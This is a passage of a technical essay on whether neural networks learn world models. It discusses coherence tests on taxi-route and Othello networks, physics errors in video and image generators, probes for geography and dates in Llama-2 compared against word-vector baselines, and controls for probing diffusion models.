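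The networks score very well on the usual measures. All three produce valid routes for at least 96% of new origin-destination pairs, and the one trained on shortest paths finds the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe recovers the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The table shows their results on the new tests, along with those of the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained in their original study. The last column gives the share of routes or games that stayed valid when, at each step, a program had a 10% chance of replacing the network's choice with the legal option the network ranked lowest.

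| Training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The tests are somewhat unfair to the networks trained on shortest paths. Someone driving the shortest route never turns away from the destination, so a good model of such drivers should give many legal turns a probability below 1%. The tests then count those turns as impossible under the model. This objection doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks, which still failed the compression test half the time.

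Even that result may reflect very few mistakes. If a continuation averages 50 turns, the program checks about 1,500 turns for each pair of sequences, and one independent mistake in roughly 2,200 turns would make half the pairs fail. Vafa and colleagues report that the same network scores 100% when the continuations are only one turn long. But the Othello network trained on random games passes an equally strict test, so the standard can be met.

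The strongest evidence that the errors are more than slips is a street map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes. Vafa and colleagues had the network produce 6,400 routes and looked for a map that would make as many of them valid as possible. Their algorithm used real streets unless a route required a false one, in which case it chose the false street that made the most of the following directions valid. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above the rest of the city. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

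This is a good control, but the routes were harder than usual because the researchers picked origins and destinations at random from the whole map. About 20% of the network's routes were invalid. The researchers got similar maps when they sampled the pairs in the same way as the training data.

In practice, the network trained on shortest paths handles detours poorly. With a 1% chance of an adversarial detour at each step, its share of valid routes falls from 99% to 66%. At that rate, only about a third of 40-step routes would include any detour, so if that length is typical, a single detour usually makes the route invalid.

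The probe result and the map are compatible. The probe recovers the taxi's position, which the network can represent accurately without representing which streets leave each intersection. The network may well contain a world model in the map sense, with the taxi's position as the state, but it lacks a consistent model of how one position leads to another.

Large language models had similar trouble with logic puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when Vafa and colleagues gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21 on compression. Qwen 1.5 had the best score, 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

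### Why the training games matter

The Othello network trained on random games passes both tests of coherence, even though Singh and colleagues found hundreds of rule-based neurons in a network of the same kind. A patchwork mechanism is therefore poor evidence for the patchwork view's other claim, that the model is incoherent.

The network trained on championship games fails almost completely on compression, although it plays legal games when it chooses its own moves. In random games, any legal move can follow a position, regardless of the order of moves that produced it, so a network predicts better if it treats orders that lead to the same board as equivalent. Strong players follow a much smaller set of openings, and a network can predict many of their moves from the exact sequence so far. If a board rarely occurs after an unusual order of moves, training does little to correct a network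 that treats that order differently. Championship games also contain few of the terrible moves that an adversarial detour introduces.

The amount of data differs too. Li and colleagues had far fewer championship games than random ones, so the Othello comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. The taxi networks provide a little evidence on this. The simulated-traffic network was trained on more than ten times as many routes as the shortest-path one and was about 17 times larger, yet it did no better on compression. The random-walk network was the same size as the simulated-traffic one but was trained on about three times as many routes, and it did far better. Variety is the more likely explanation, though a controlled test would keep the number of routes fixed.

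### Moving balls and the nearest training case

Coverage matters at least as much for video. For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos in which simple shapes obey exact laws of mechanics. Separate sets of videos show a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a parabola. The network receives the first three frames, which are enough to determine the speed, and generates the rest. A program then measures each ball's velocity in the generated frames and compares it with the simulator's.

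Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data, the largest network in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012 for the ball at constant speed, close to the 0.010 measured in the same way from the true video. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger networks reduced the error inside the range but not outside it. Outside the range, for example, a medium-sized network had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

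New combinations of familiar objects were easier. For this test, Kang and colleagues used a simulator with eight types of object, such as bars, jars and balls, four of which appear in each video along with a red ball. This gives 70 combinations. They kept ten for testing and judged by eye whether the generated videos looked physically wrong:

| Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
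|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Each added combination brought 100,000 more videos, so the amount of data grew with its variety. But a network trained on only six combinations already did well on those six, which suggests that it lacked variety.

This result affects how to interpret the Othello edits, in which Othello-GPT predicted correct moves for boards that no legal game can reach. Those boards are new arrangements of ordinary discs on ordinary squares, so they are more like new combinations of objects than like a ball moving faster than any in training. Othello has nothing like speed that could fall outside the training range.

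Kang and colleagues think their networks imitate the most similar training video when given inputs outside the training range. They trained one network on videos of fast balls moving right, and another on the same videos plus mirror images, in which the balls move left. They then gave both networks the opening frames of a video of a slow ball moving right. The first network tended to make the ball move too fast. The second sometimes made it reverse direction just after the opening frames, as if a leftward video had been the closest match, even though no law of motion in the training data allows that.

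Kang and colleagues also tested which properties determine the match. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network that received a red square turned it into a ball in all 1,400 test cases of this kind. Colour therefore took priority over shape. Similar comparisons led them to the order colour, size, velocity, shape. Shape's place at the bottom is the best supported part of this order. The ranking of size above velocity is less certain, because the networks kept both in most of the new combinations and only slightly preferred size, according to the project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*

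The network can fill gaps smoothly within the range of its training data, which copying the nearest case wouldn't achieve alone, but it doesn't extend the pattern beyond that range. When the training data covered only very slow and very fast balls, those starting at middle speeds drifted towards one extreme or the other. With a smaller gap, the network mostly produced the right speeds. For collisions, it did well even on combinations of speeds that the researchers had removed, provided that training data surrounded them.

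The network is unlikely to have failed because it had trouble detecting the ball's speed. When the researchers also gave it the initial state as numbers, its errors outside the range were slightly higher, and when they added a description in words instead, the errors were much higher.

These were small networks, with at most 456 million parameters, trained from scratch on a few kinds of cartoon motion. Commercial generators are trained on a far wider range of speeds. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with believable gravity, momentum and deformation. But bouncing balls are common in real video, so Veo's success could come from similar training examples as easily as from a general law. Kang and colleagues looked only at outputs, so their results don't show whether the networks represent the ball's position and speed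 internally. A network could represent both and still apply the wrong rule to an unfamiliar speed.

### Lines that should meet

Perspective puts an exact constraint on still pictures. A simple camera projects a point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) to the picture position (*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*), where *f* is the focal length. If a straight line runs in the direction (*a*, *b*, *c*), with *c* not zero, its image approaches (*fa*/*c*, *fb*/*c*) as the line recedes, wherever the line starts. All lines with the same direction therefore approach the same *vanishing point*. *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023) explains that one can check a picture by extending the edges that are parallel in the scene and seeing whether they meet at a single point. A photograph passes this check automatically, but a generator's usual training does not directly enforce the rule.

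Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 3. They generated pictures from captions of real photographs, then used an ordinary pixel-based classifier to find cases where it couldn't tell real from generated or got the answer wrong. On these cases they ran three classifiers that received no pixels. One received only detected line segments, another an estimate of the perspective at each point, and the last only the outlines of objects and their shadows. The three classifiers' scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

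The title claims that generative models "don't know Projective Geometry", which is more than the result shows. A classifier can separate two sets of pictures without finding an error in either, for example if generated rooms contain more straight edges or tend to face the viewer. The researchers' maps of which regions influenced the classifiers do highlight visible mistakes in some pictures, but directly measuring how far the lines miss each other would provide better evidence.

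Sarkar and colleagues discuss the probing studies by Chen and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, and suggest that generators can't fully turn the geometry they represent into accurate pictures. The probing results and the errors in the pictures may conflict less than this implies. A depth probe is scored on whether it places, for example, a wall behind a chair and at roughly the right distance. A line that misses its vanishing point by a few degrees would hardly change that score.

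These generators are now old, and the evidence on later ones is patchy:

- *ControlVP* (2025) still treats inconsistent vanishing points as a problem worth correcting, but the generators it names are largely the same ones.
- In July 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025), the image-forensics researcher Hany Farid was still using vanishing points and shadows to detect generated pictures.
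- *PICABench* (2025) measures whether edited pictures are physically realistic. On items about light and reflection, GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro were right 59–71% of the time, compared with 53–62% for their predecessors.
- Vargas (2026), in *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, tried ChatGPT Images 2.0, Nano Banana 2 and Meta Muse, and found that the obvious failures were fading.

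Image generators have clearly improved, but light was still a weak point in late 2025. It is harder to say how well the 2026 generators handle perspective just from looking at their pictures. People are bad at noticing small errors in perspective, which is why forensic analysts draw the perspective lines.

The false map and the bad perspective are similar errors. Nearly every turn in a taxi route is legal, and each edge in a generated room looks like an edge in a real room, but the turns don't fit one street plan and the edges don't fit one camera. This may be because both kinds of network are trained to minimize a sum of local errors, over tokens or over positions in a latent. A perfect predictor would still be coherent, since real routes come from one city and real photographs obey perspective. But a nearly perfect one can keep a global inconsistency that adds only a little error at each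 token or position.

One difference is that each street a network produces can be checked on its own against the real Manhattan. A generated room doesn't depict a real one, so its edges can be wrong only by being inconsistent with each other.

### Could a scene pass the same tests?

Existing benchmarks mostly judge one video at a time. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video a point for each of five physical laws it obeys, such as gravity and the rule that solid objects don't pass through each other. A generator could get full marks for two videos of the same room while putting the door in a different place in each. Vafa and colleagues designed their tests to catch this kind of contradiction by comparing what follows two different histories. They suspect that their ideas extend beyond finite automata but leave this to future work.

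For a video generator that accepts camera movements, the tokens could be the movements and the state could be the room plus the camera's position. A compression test would send the camera to the same spot by two routes and check whether everything already shown is still in the same place. A distinction test could use two clips that end on the same blank wall, one after showing a red chair and the other after showing a blue one, with the chair now behind the camera. When the camera turns around, the chair should be the same color as before.

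This is harder than it is with Othello. Camera positions are continuous, so the researcher has to decide how close two positions must be to count as the same. The generator may also fill in parts of the room that no frame has shown differently each time and still be consistent. And a diffusion model doesn't supply a probability for each possible next frame, whereas a language model supplies one for each possible next token, so the researcher would have to generate many continuations and compare the two collections.

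A still picture has no history, but pairs of edges could play a similar part. Any two floorboards give an estimate of their vanishing point. Every pair should give the same point, and edges that run in another direction should give a different one. Someone still has to decide which edges are meant to be parallel, which is easy for floorboards but hard for a heap of books.

Games avoid most of these problems. Breakout's memory records the exact state of the game, and different sequences of joystick movements can lead to the same state. DIAMOND is a diffusion network that simulates the game. A researcher could give it two such histories, each followed by the same further movements, and check whether the ball and the bricks end up in the same places.

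## Whether the decoded structure was already in the data

A probe can recover a map from a network that did little to build one, because the map may already be present in the input or in simple statistics of the training data that any learner would pick up. This fairly clearly doesn't explain the result for Othello-GPT, where a probe recovers the flipped discs even though a summary of the move list leaves them out. The question is much harder to settle for ordinary language.

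### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered the best-known map of this kind from Llama-2, a family of Meta language models. They collected six sets of names with known positions in space or time and trained linear probes to predict those positions. The table gives R² on held-out names for the smallest and largest models.

| Names | Number | Target | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
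|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

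For each name, they saved the activations at its last token and fitted a ridge probe, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖².

*A* has one row of activations per name, *Y* contains the true coordinates or dates, and *W* contains the probe's weights. The penalty matters because even the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 activations per name, enough for a probe to memorise much of its training set.

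The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe scored only slightly higher than a linear one (0.926 against 0.911 on world places for the largest model). Putting a request for the latitude and longitude before the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered the scores noticeably.

Gurnee and Tegmark identified the main weakness of such a result themselves. If the network has a separate feature for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan", a probe could score well by assigning each feature the coordinates of that country's centre. The probe would have learned the geometry from the labels, and the network would represent only which country each place is in.

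To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They scored each prediction by its *proximity error*, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target place's true location than the target's own predicted position is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put left-out countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map, since features for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

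They also found individual "space neurons" and "time neurons", which track location or date across different kinds of name and have weights that point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. These neurons weren't given coordinates during training, so the probe can't have created all of the geometry. But a neuron that responded to vocabulary associated with eastern countries would also track longitude.

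Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that their evidence favours coherent representations over "an enormous collection of superficial statistics", and that Llama-2 has "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim that it has a model of how the world changes.

### The same probes on word vectors

Their study lacked a comparison with the superficial statistics themselves. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the probes on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on which words occur near it. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name and the order of its words was lost. He kept the same probes and the same split between training and test names.

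These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50–0.59 and year of death with 0.42–0.57, depending on the set of vectors. His own probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 got 0.87 and 0.78, close to the published figures. GloVe, one of the sets, was trained on 6 billion tokens of text, and Llama-2 on about 2 trillion. A far simpler method using far less text could therefore explain roughly half the variance.

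Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes across the map, to find out what such a probe could be using. Names of eastern places are more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names of western places to American universities such as Purdue, and names of southern places to "dengue". A weighted sum of many such similarities gives a rough position, even though no single word specifies a coordinate.

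An averaged vector can't distinguish Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts. Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors, one fixed vector for every Wikipedia article. The algorithm fits each vector to predict the words around links to its article and which other articles that article is linked with. The table covers only names that have such a vector.

| Source of vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
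|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On year of death, the entity vectors nearly match Llama-2 and beat Pythia, a smaller open language model. Barenholtz says they also match Pythia on places, which is true of R², but Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. R² depends heavily on the worst misses, so two probes can have the same R² even when one is much more accurate for a typical city.

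He acknowledges that the entity vectors also have an unfair advantage. They already distinguish places that share a name, such as Cambridge in England and Cambridge in Massachusetts, and they were computed from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. He presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations *can* support most of this decoding.

Other controls that seem to exclude vocabulary can fail in the same way. As evidence that directions inside the model track concepts rather than words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories that convey an emotion without naming it. But such stories can still contain related words, such as "funeral" and "tears" in a story about grief. Using only averaged word vectors, Barenholtz identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time in stories that another researcher had generated from the same instructions, compared with about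 8% for guessing.

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) ordered texts by date along a direction from early to late examples, and took this as support for Gurnee and Tegmark. Their control directions, made from randomly chosen texts, guard against chance patterns. But presidential speeches from neighbouring years also tend to mention the same wars and budgets, which could produce the same ordering.

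### The right country, but where in it?

An R² of 0.88 does not require a detailed map. Barenholtz scored an *oracle* that is told each place's true country and always answers with the average coordinates of that country's places in the training set. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. It puts Marseille and Lille in the same spot, but that error is small on the scale of the globe. An oracle for historical figures that is told only the century scores 1.00 after rounding.

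Llama-2 therefore scores lower than perfect sorting by country would. When Barenholtz replaced each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe.

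Another of his analyses favours the language models more than these figures do. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country label could predict, and trained a new probe on the remainder. Overall R² fell to about zero, as expected, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe's training put little weight on fine detail, because placing a town correctly within France reduces the total error very little.

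The original probe's weak ordering therefore understates how much geography Llama-2 encodes. Barenholtz also removed whatever the averaged word vectors could predict beyond the country, and the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. This is the best evidence in his study that the model encodes more than country labels and simple word associations, although richer word statistics might also explain the remaining correlations.

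In a harder version of the held-out test, he removed a whole continent at a time. Predictions from every source of vectors were then less accurate than guessing the average location of the missing places. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median longitude error was about 152 degrees when the Americas were held out. Llama-2 did slightly better on historical periods, with an R² of 0.19 against −0.11 for GloVe. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was easier because a missing country still had its neighbours in the training data.

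Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding on new names can't distinguish a representation of the world from distributional associations. He does not claim that language models lack world models. He adds that his comparison does not cover interventions such as those on Othello-GPT, and that the largest model he tested was Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters.

### Why the months form a circle

It may seem strange that counting neighbouring words should produce a map at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why it does. Let *P*ᵢ be the frequency of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the frequency with which words *i* and *j* occur near each other. Word-embedding algorithms in effect start from a matrix with entries

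*M*ᵢⱼ ≈ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

which are positive when two words occur together more often than chance. The vectors they learn are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.)

The theory's central assumption is a symmetry: *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the things that the two words refer to. For months, this means only the gap in the calendar matters, so "January" is associated with "February" exactly as strongly as "July" is with "August". Suppose the entries are

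| Gap in months | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in *M* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

December and January are one month apart, so each row of the 12×12 matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix *circulant*.

Now give month *j* the angle *θ*ⱼ = 30° × *j* and multiply the matrix by the list of values cos *θ*ⱼ. In the row for month *j*, the month *d* places later and the month *d* places earlier have the same entry, and

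cos(*θ*ⱼ + 30°*d*) + cos(*θ*ⱼ − 30°*d*) = 2 cos *θ*ⱼ cos(30°*d*).

Every term therefore contains the factor cos *θ*ⱼ. The matrix returns the same list, multiplied by

3 + 2(2 cos 30° + cos 60° − cos 120° − 2 cos 150°) − 3 cos 180° ≈ 14.9.

The list of cosines is thus an eigenvector, and the same steps show that the list of sines is another with the same eigenvalue. The other eigenvectors are a constant and waves that complete two or more cycles a year, and in this example their eigenvalues are all 2 or less. The slowest cosine and sine account for about 83% of the total. If we plot each month using these two as coordinates, it falls at (cos *θ*ⱼ, sin *θ*ⱼ), up to a scaling factor. The twelve months form a circle in calendar order, although the algorithm's input did not include a calendar.

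A circulant matrix guarantees waves, but it doesn't guarantee that the slowest wave is the strongest. In a collection of quarterly financial reports, months three apart might occur together most often. A wave that repeats every three months could then dominate, and the months would fall into three clusters. The circle appears because, in ordinary text, the association between months weakens steadily as the gap between them grows. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits the Wikipedia data well, and they observed the circle in word vectors and inside large language models.

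The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the entries for pairs of months from a matrix for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia and recomputed the vectors. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) The circle survives because thousands of other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the order of the months can be recovered from words that aren't months. As the number of seasonal words grows, so do the leading eigenvalues, and the 144 deleted entries matter less. Adding the months to a handful of strongly seasonal words reconstructs the circle, but adding them to number words doesn't.

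The same reasoning applies to years, which form an open curve because they don't repeat in a cycle, and to places, where the waves run across a map. Karkada and colleagues can't solve the equations exactly for irregularly spaced places such as the US states, but when computed numerically, the leading components vary slowly across the country, both in theory and in real models.

A linear probe for latitude then adds these waves together, as a Fourier series builds a straight line from sines. Slow waves capture the rough position, and finer detail requires many more waves. On a map, the squared error falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of components, so halving it takes about four times as many. This fits Barenholtz's finding that probes usually get the country right but are much less reliable about the position within it.

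It may also explain the failure on held-out continents. A sum of waves that fits four continents need not fit a fifth, even if the network's own map covers all five. Longitude is also an awkward label because it jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific. The first Othello study showed that probing for the wrong label can hide much of what a network represents.

### Does learning the statistics amount to having a model?

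A defender of world models can accept this and reply that the text has this structure because the world does. "Ski" and "December" occur together because people in the northern hemisphere ski in winter. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the time of year is a hidden variable that drives the word counts, and the word vectors recover it. Working out a hidden cause from its effects is a large part of what people normally mean by modelling. If a model had to contain structure that was absent from the evidence, nobody could learn one. Karkada and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that such models develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone.

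This reply is right about world models in the map sense, but it implies that the averaged GloVe vectors also contain a crude world model, with a typical error of 3,480 km. We then learn much less about what a large network adds from finding a map inside Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark treated superficial statistics and a coherent representation as alternatives, but they evidently are not alternatives for coarse geography.

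The condition that a world model be *learned* does not settle the matter. Li and colleagues, who include this condition in their 2025 definition, say Gurnee and Tegmark's result needs more work before anyone can call it learned, because word co-occurrence already contains a rough linear model of geography. But the condition concerns the network's input, and Llama-2's input is a name, not a table of word counts.

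A place name alone gives some geographic information, since places ending in "shire" are mostly English. Each token has one fixed vector before Llama-2 does any processing, and Barenholtz found that the average of these vectors over a name predicts latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.53 and 0.60. A linear function of that average is a linear function of which tokens the name contains. Only the rise to 0.88 therefore meets the condition, because about half the variance is already predictable from the tokens.

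Comparing a network with word vectors is a different test, which checks whether a much simpler learner would do nearly as well given similar text. A result can pass one test and fail the other. For example, Lyon's location is not in the letters of its name, so a network has to learn it from text, but a word-counting algorithm can learn it too.

A better test, which Barenholtz suggests, would use items whose described location differs from what their names and the words that usually appear near them imply. For example, a passage could describe a town in Nebraska that has a French name, French street signs and a good bakery, and researchers could check whether a probe decodes Nebraska. Unlike a fixed vector for the town's name, a language model's activations can change with the passage. Context does help in an easier case. Karkada and colleagues report that when a prompt makes clear that "May"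 is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

### What takes the place of word vectors for pictures

Researchers who probe image generators face the same two questions: whether a simple function could have recovered depth from the denoiser's input, and whether a simpler learner, given the same pictures, would have found it. The table lists five possible controls and shows whether Chen and colleagues reported each one for Stable Diffusion.

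| Control | Closest equivalent in text | Reported for Stable Diffusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the raw latent of the finished picture | probe on the tokens of a name | no, but they probed a layer of the VAE that processes it |
| Probe on the noised latent at each step | summary of the moves so far in Othello | no, again only through the VAE |
| Untrained network | untrained network | yes |
| Depth estimator run on the half-made picture | reading the answer from the model's next-word probabilities | yes, but only as example pictures without scores |
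| Average depth at each pixel position | always predicting the average coordinates | no |

The noised latent is the strictest input control, since it is what the denoiser receives. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) notes that a layer's activations are a fixed function of the noisy input, the text and the step number. By the data-processing inequality, they can't contain more information about the result than those inputs do. So if depth can be decoded from the denoiser, the information was already in the latent and the prompt, and a control can only measure how hard it is to extract.

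How hard a property looks to decode depends on the probe. Ghorbani showed this with 360 videos from IntPhys, a benchmark that pairs physically possible events with impossible ones. He encoded the videos with the VAE of the video generator Wan 2.1. Linear probes on the clean latents identified the possible video in only 50–54% of pairs, which is close to chance and had led earlier researchers to conclude that the latent lacks this information. He then computed the absolute size of the change from each latent frame to the next, separately for each region of the picture. This step required no training, and a linear probe on these sizes identified the possible video in 78% of pairs. A linear probe's failure on the raw latent is therefore weak evidence that the network built the property itself.

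The same caution applies to studies that do include the noised latent. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) found that gravity stays much easier to decode from video generators than from their input, whereas a rolling ball's motion eventually becomes as easy to decode from the clean latent as from the generators. Both probes were linear.

Chen and colleagues' probe on the VAE is a reasonable substitute for some of this. It did poorly on depth, which also partly answers the question about a simpler learner, because it suggests that not all training on pictures makes depth easy to read. But they probed only one layer of the VAE, with a linear probe, so a simple nonlinear feature of the latent, such as local contrast or blur, might still predict depth well.

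A closer equivalent to word vectors would be an algorithm that learned only the simplest statistics of small patches of pixels. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* that these statistics shape what image networks learn. In patches of 16×16 pixels, eight of the 768 directions account for 90% of the variance. In a network trained to predict the clean picture, the 64 directions with the most variance accounted for 61.5% of the input sensitivity, and the 64 with the least accounted for 0.04%.

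Liang and colleagues then rescaled the patches so that all directions varied equally. The rescaling is reversible, so it destroys no information, but the generated pictures became far worse, and linear probes could no longer decode the picture's subject well from the network. This result is about subject, not depth, but it suggests that the leading patch directions play a similar role to the leading co-occurrence eigenvectors in text. A depth probe on those patch directions, perhaps with each patch's neighbours included, would therefore be an informative baseline that needs little compute.

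The untrained network is a useful control for pictures because it still passes along a scrambled version of the layout. It would be much less useful for places, because a network with random weights cannot associate Lyon with France. Any trained model therefore beats it, and that result doesn't show whether the decoded structure was already in the word statistics.

An average depth map would be the easiest control to add. Things near the bottom of a picture are usually closer, so a single average map would predict part of every label. Chen and colleagues considered it unlikely that their probes had memorised the usual locations of objects, because the pictures were so varied. Their depth probe also uses the same weights at every position, which prevents it from storing an average map directly. But the activations may encode each position's place in the frame, and the probe could use that.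 To match the trained denoiser, the average map would need to remove about three quarters of the untrained network's squared error. That seems too much for a collection of rooms, vehicles and people, but the map could plausibly account for some of the improvement.

A prompt can also imply part of a scene's layout. One that mentions a hotel room implies a floor, a back wall and probably a bed, much as a place's country implies its rough coordinates. For images, the equivalent of the country oracle would predict the average depth map for that type of scene. Researchers could subtract this average from both the labels and the probe's predictions and check whether the remainders agree. Ghorbani did this for generated human movements by sampling every prompt several times. Chen and colleagues used a different prompt for every picture, so their data can't be used to separate what the prompt implies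 from what is particular to one picture.

### What the half-made picture already shows

Running a depth estimator on an unfinished picture tests the output instead of the input. Chen and colleagues ran MiDaS on pictures decoded from the partly denoised latent, which are still mostly noise. But at every step the denoiser estimates all the remaining noise, and subtracting that estimate gives its current guess at the finished latent:

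*ẑ*₀ = (*z*ₜ − √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) *ε̂*) / √*ᾱ*ₜ.

Here *z*ₜ is the noisy latent, *ε̂* is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, and *ᾱ*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the noise grows. The decoded guess may be blurry, but it shows much more accurately what the network has already put into its output. If MiDaS could recover the hotel room's layout from it at step 5, finding that layout inside the network so early would be less remarkable.

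Ghorbani's results are a reason to take seriously the possibility that the decoded structure was already in the data. He studied models that generate human movement as a series of joint positions, so a program can compute physical properties exactly for the finished motion and for every intermediate guess. He set out to show that such a model represents more physics internally than appears in its output. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the finished motion's balance with an R² of 0.84. Computing balance directly from the model's current guess gave an R² of only 0.78, and a linear probe on that guess gave 0.72.

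This no longer looked like hidden knowledge once he tuned flexible probes equally carefully for the guess and the layer. The guess then scored 0.89 and the layer 0.86, and combining them gave no improvement over the guess alone. His method also detected a weak artificial signal he had planted in the layer, worth about 0.005 in R², so it would probably have detected a real gain of that size.

The speed at which jumping bodies fall was an exception. Adding a layer raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 at the same stage, though the gain had fallen below 0.02 by 60% of the way through denoising. Early on, a network can therefore contain information that Ghorbani could not yet read from its output, but most of the information that looked hidden was just easier for a linear probe to extract from the layers than from the output.

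These were motion models without a VAE, so the figures may not apply to depth in pictures. For pictures, the *emergent* condition also depends on whether MiDaS, a large network, counts as a simple function of the output. The table applies both conditions with these qualifications.

| | Learned: no equally simple function recovers it from the input | Emergent: no simple function recovers it from the output |
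|---|---|---|
| **Othello board** | Yes for the discs' colours, which depend on flips. No for which squares are occupied. | Probably. The output indicates only which moves are legal. |
| **Places in Llama-2** | Partly. The tokens of a name give about half the variance, and the rest comes from processing. A simpler learner also finds much of it. | Open. The likely next words after a city's name may reveal its country. |
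| **Depth in Stable Diffusion** | Probably, for linear functions. The VAE result supports this, but a probe on the latent itself is missing. | For the finished picture, only if a depth estimator is too complex to count as simple. For the early steps, open until someone runs one on the denoiser's current guess. |

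## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A network can compute a world model without using it to produce its output. Li and colleagues give an extreme example to explain why their definition has a separate causal condition. One layer's activations are divided into two parts, *Z* = *Z*₁ ⊕ *Z*₂. The first part contains a perfect world model, but the rest of the network takes its input only from the second. In an Othello network, *Z*₁ could hold the board and *Z*₂ a list of moves that often follow the latest one. A linear probe on the whole layer would recover every disc, since it could put all its weight on *Z*₁. But the network would choose its moves from the list, so erasing the board would not change them.

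Real networks are unlikely to have such a neat division. But a layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, and some weighted sum of them may well match a property of the world even if no later layer computes that sum.

### Control tasks

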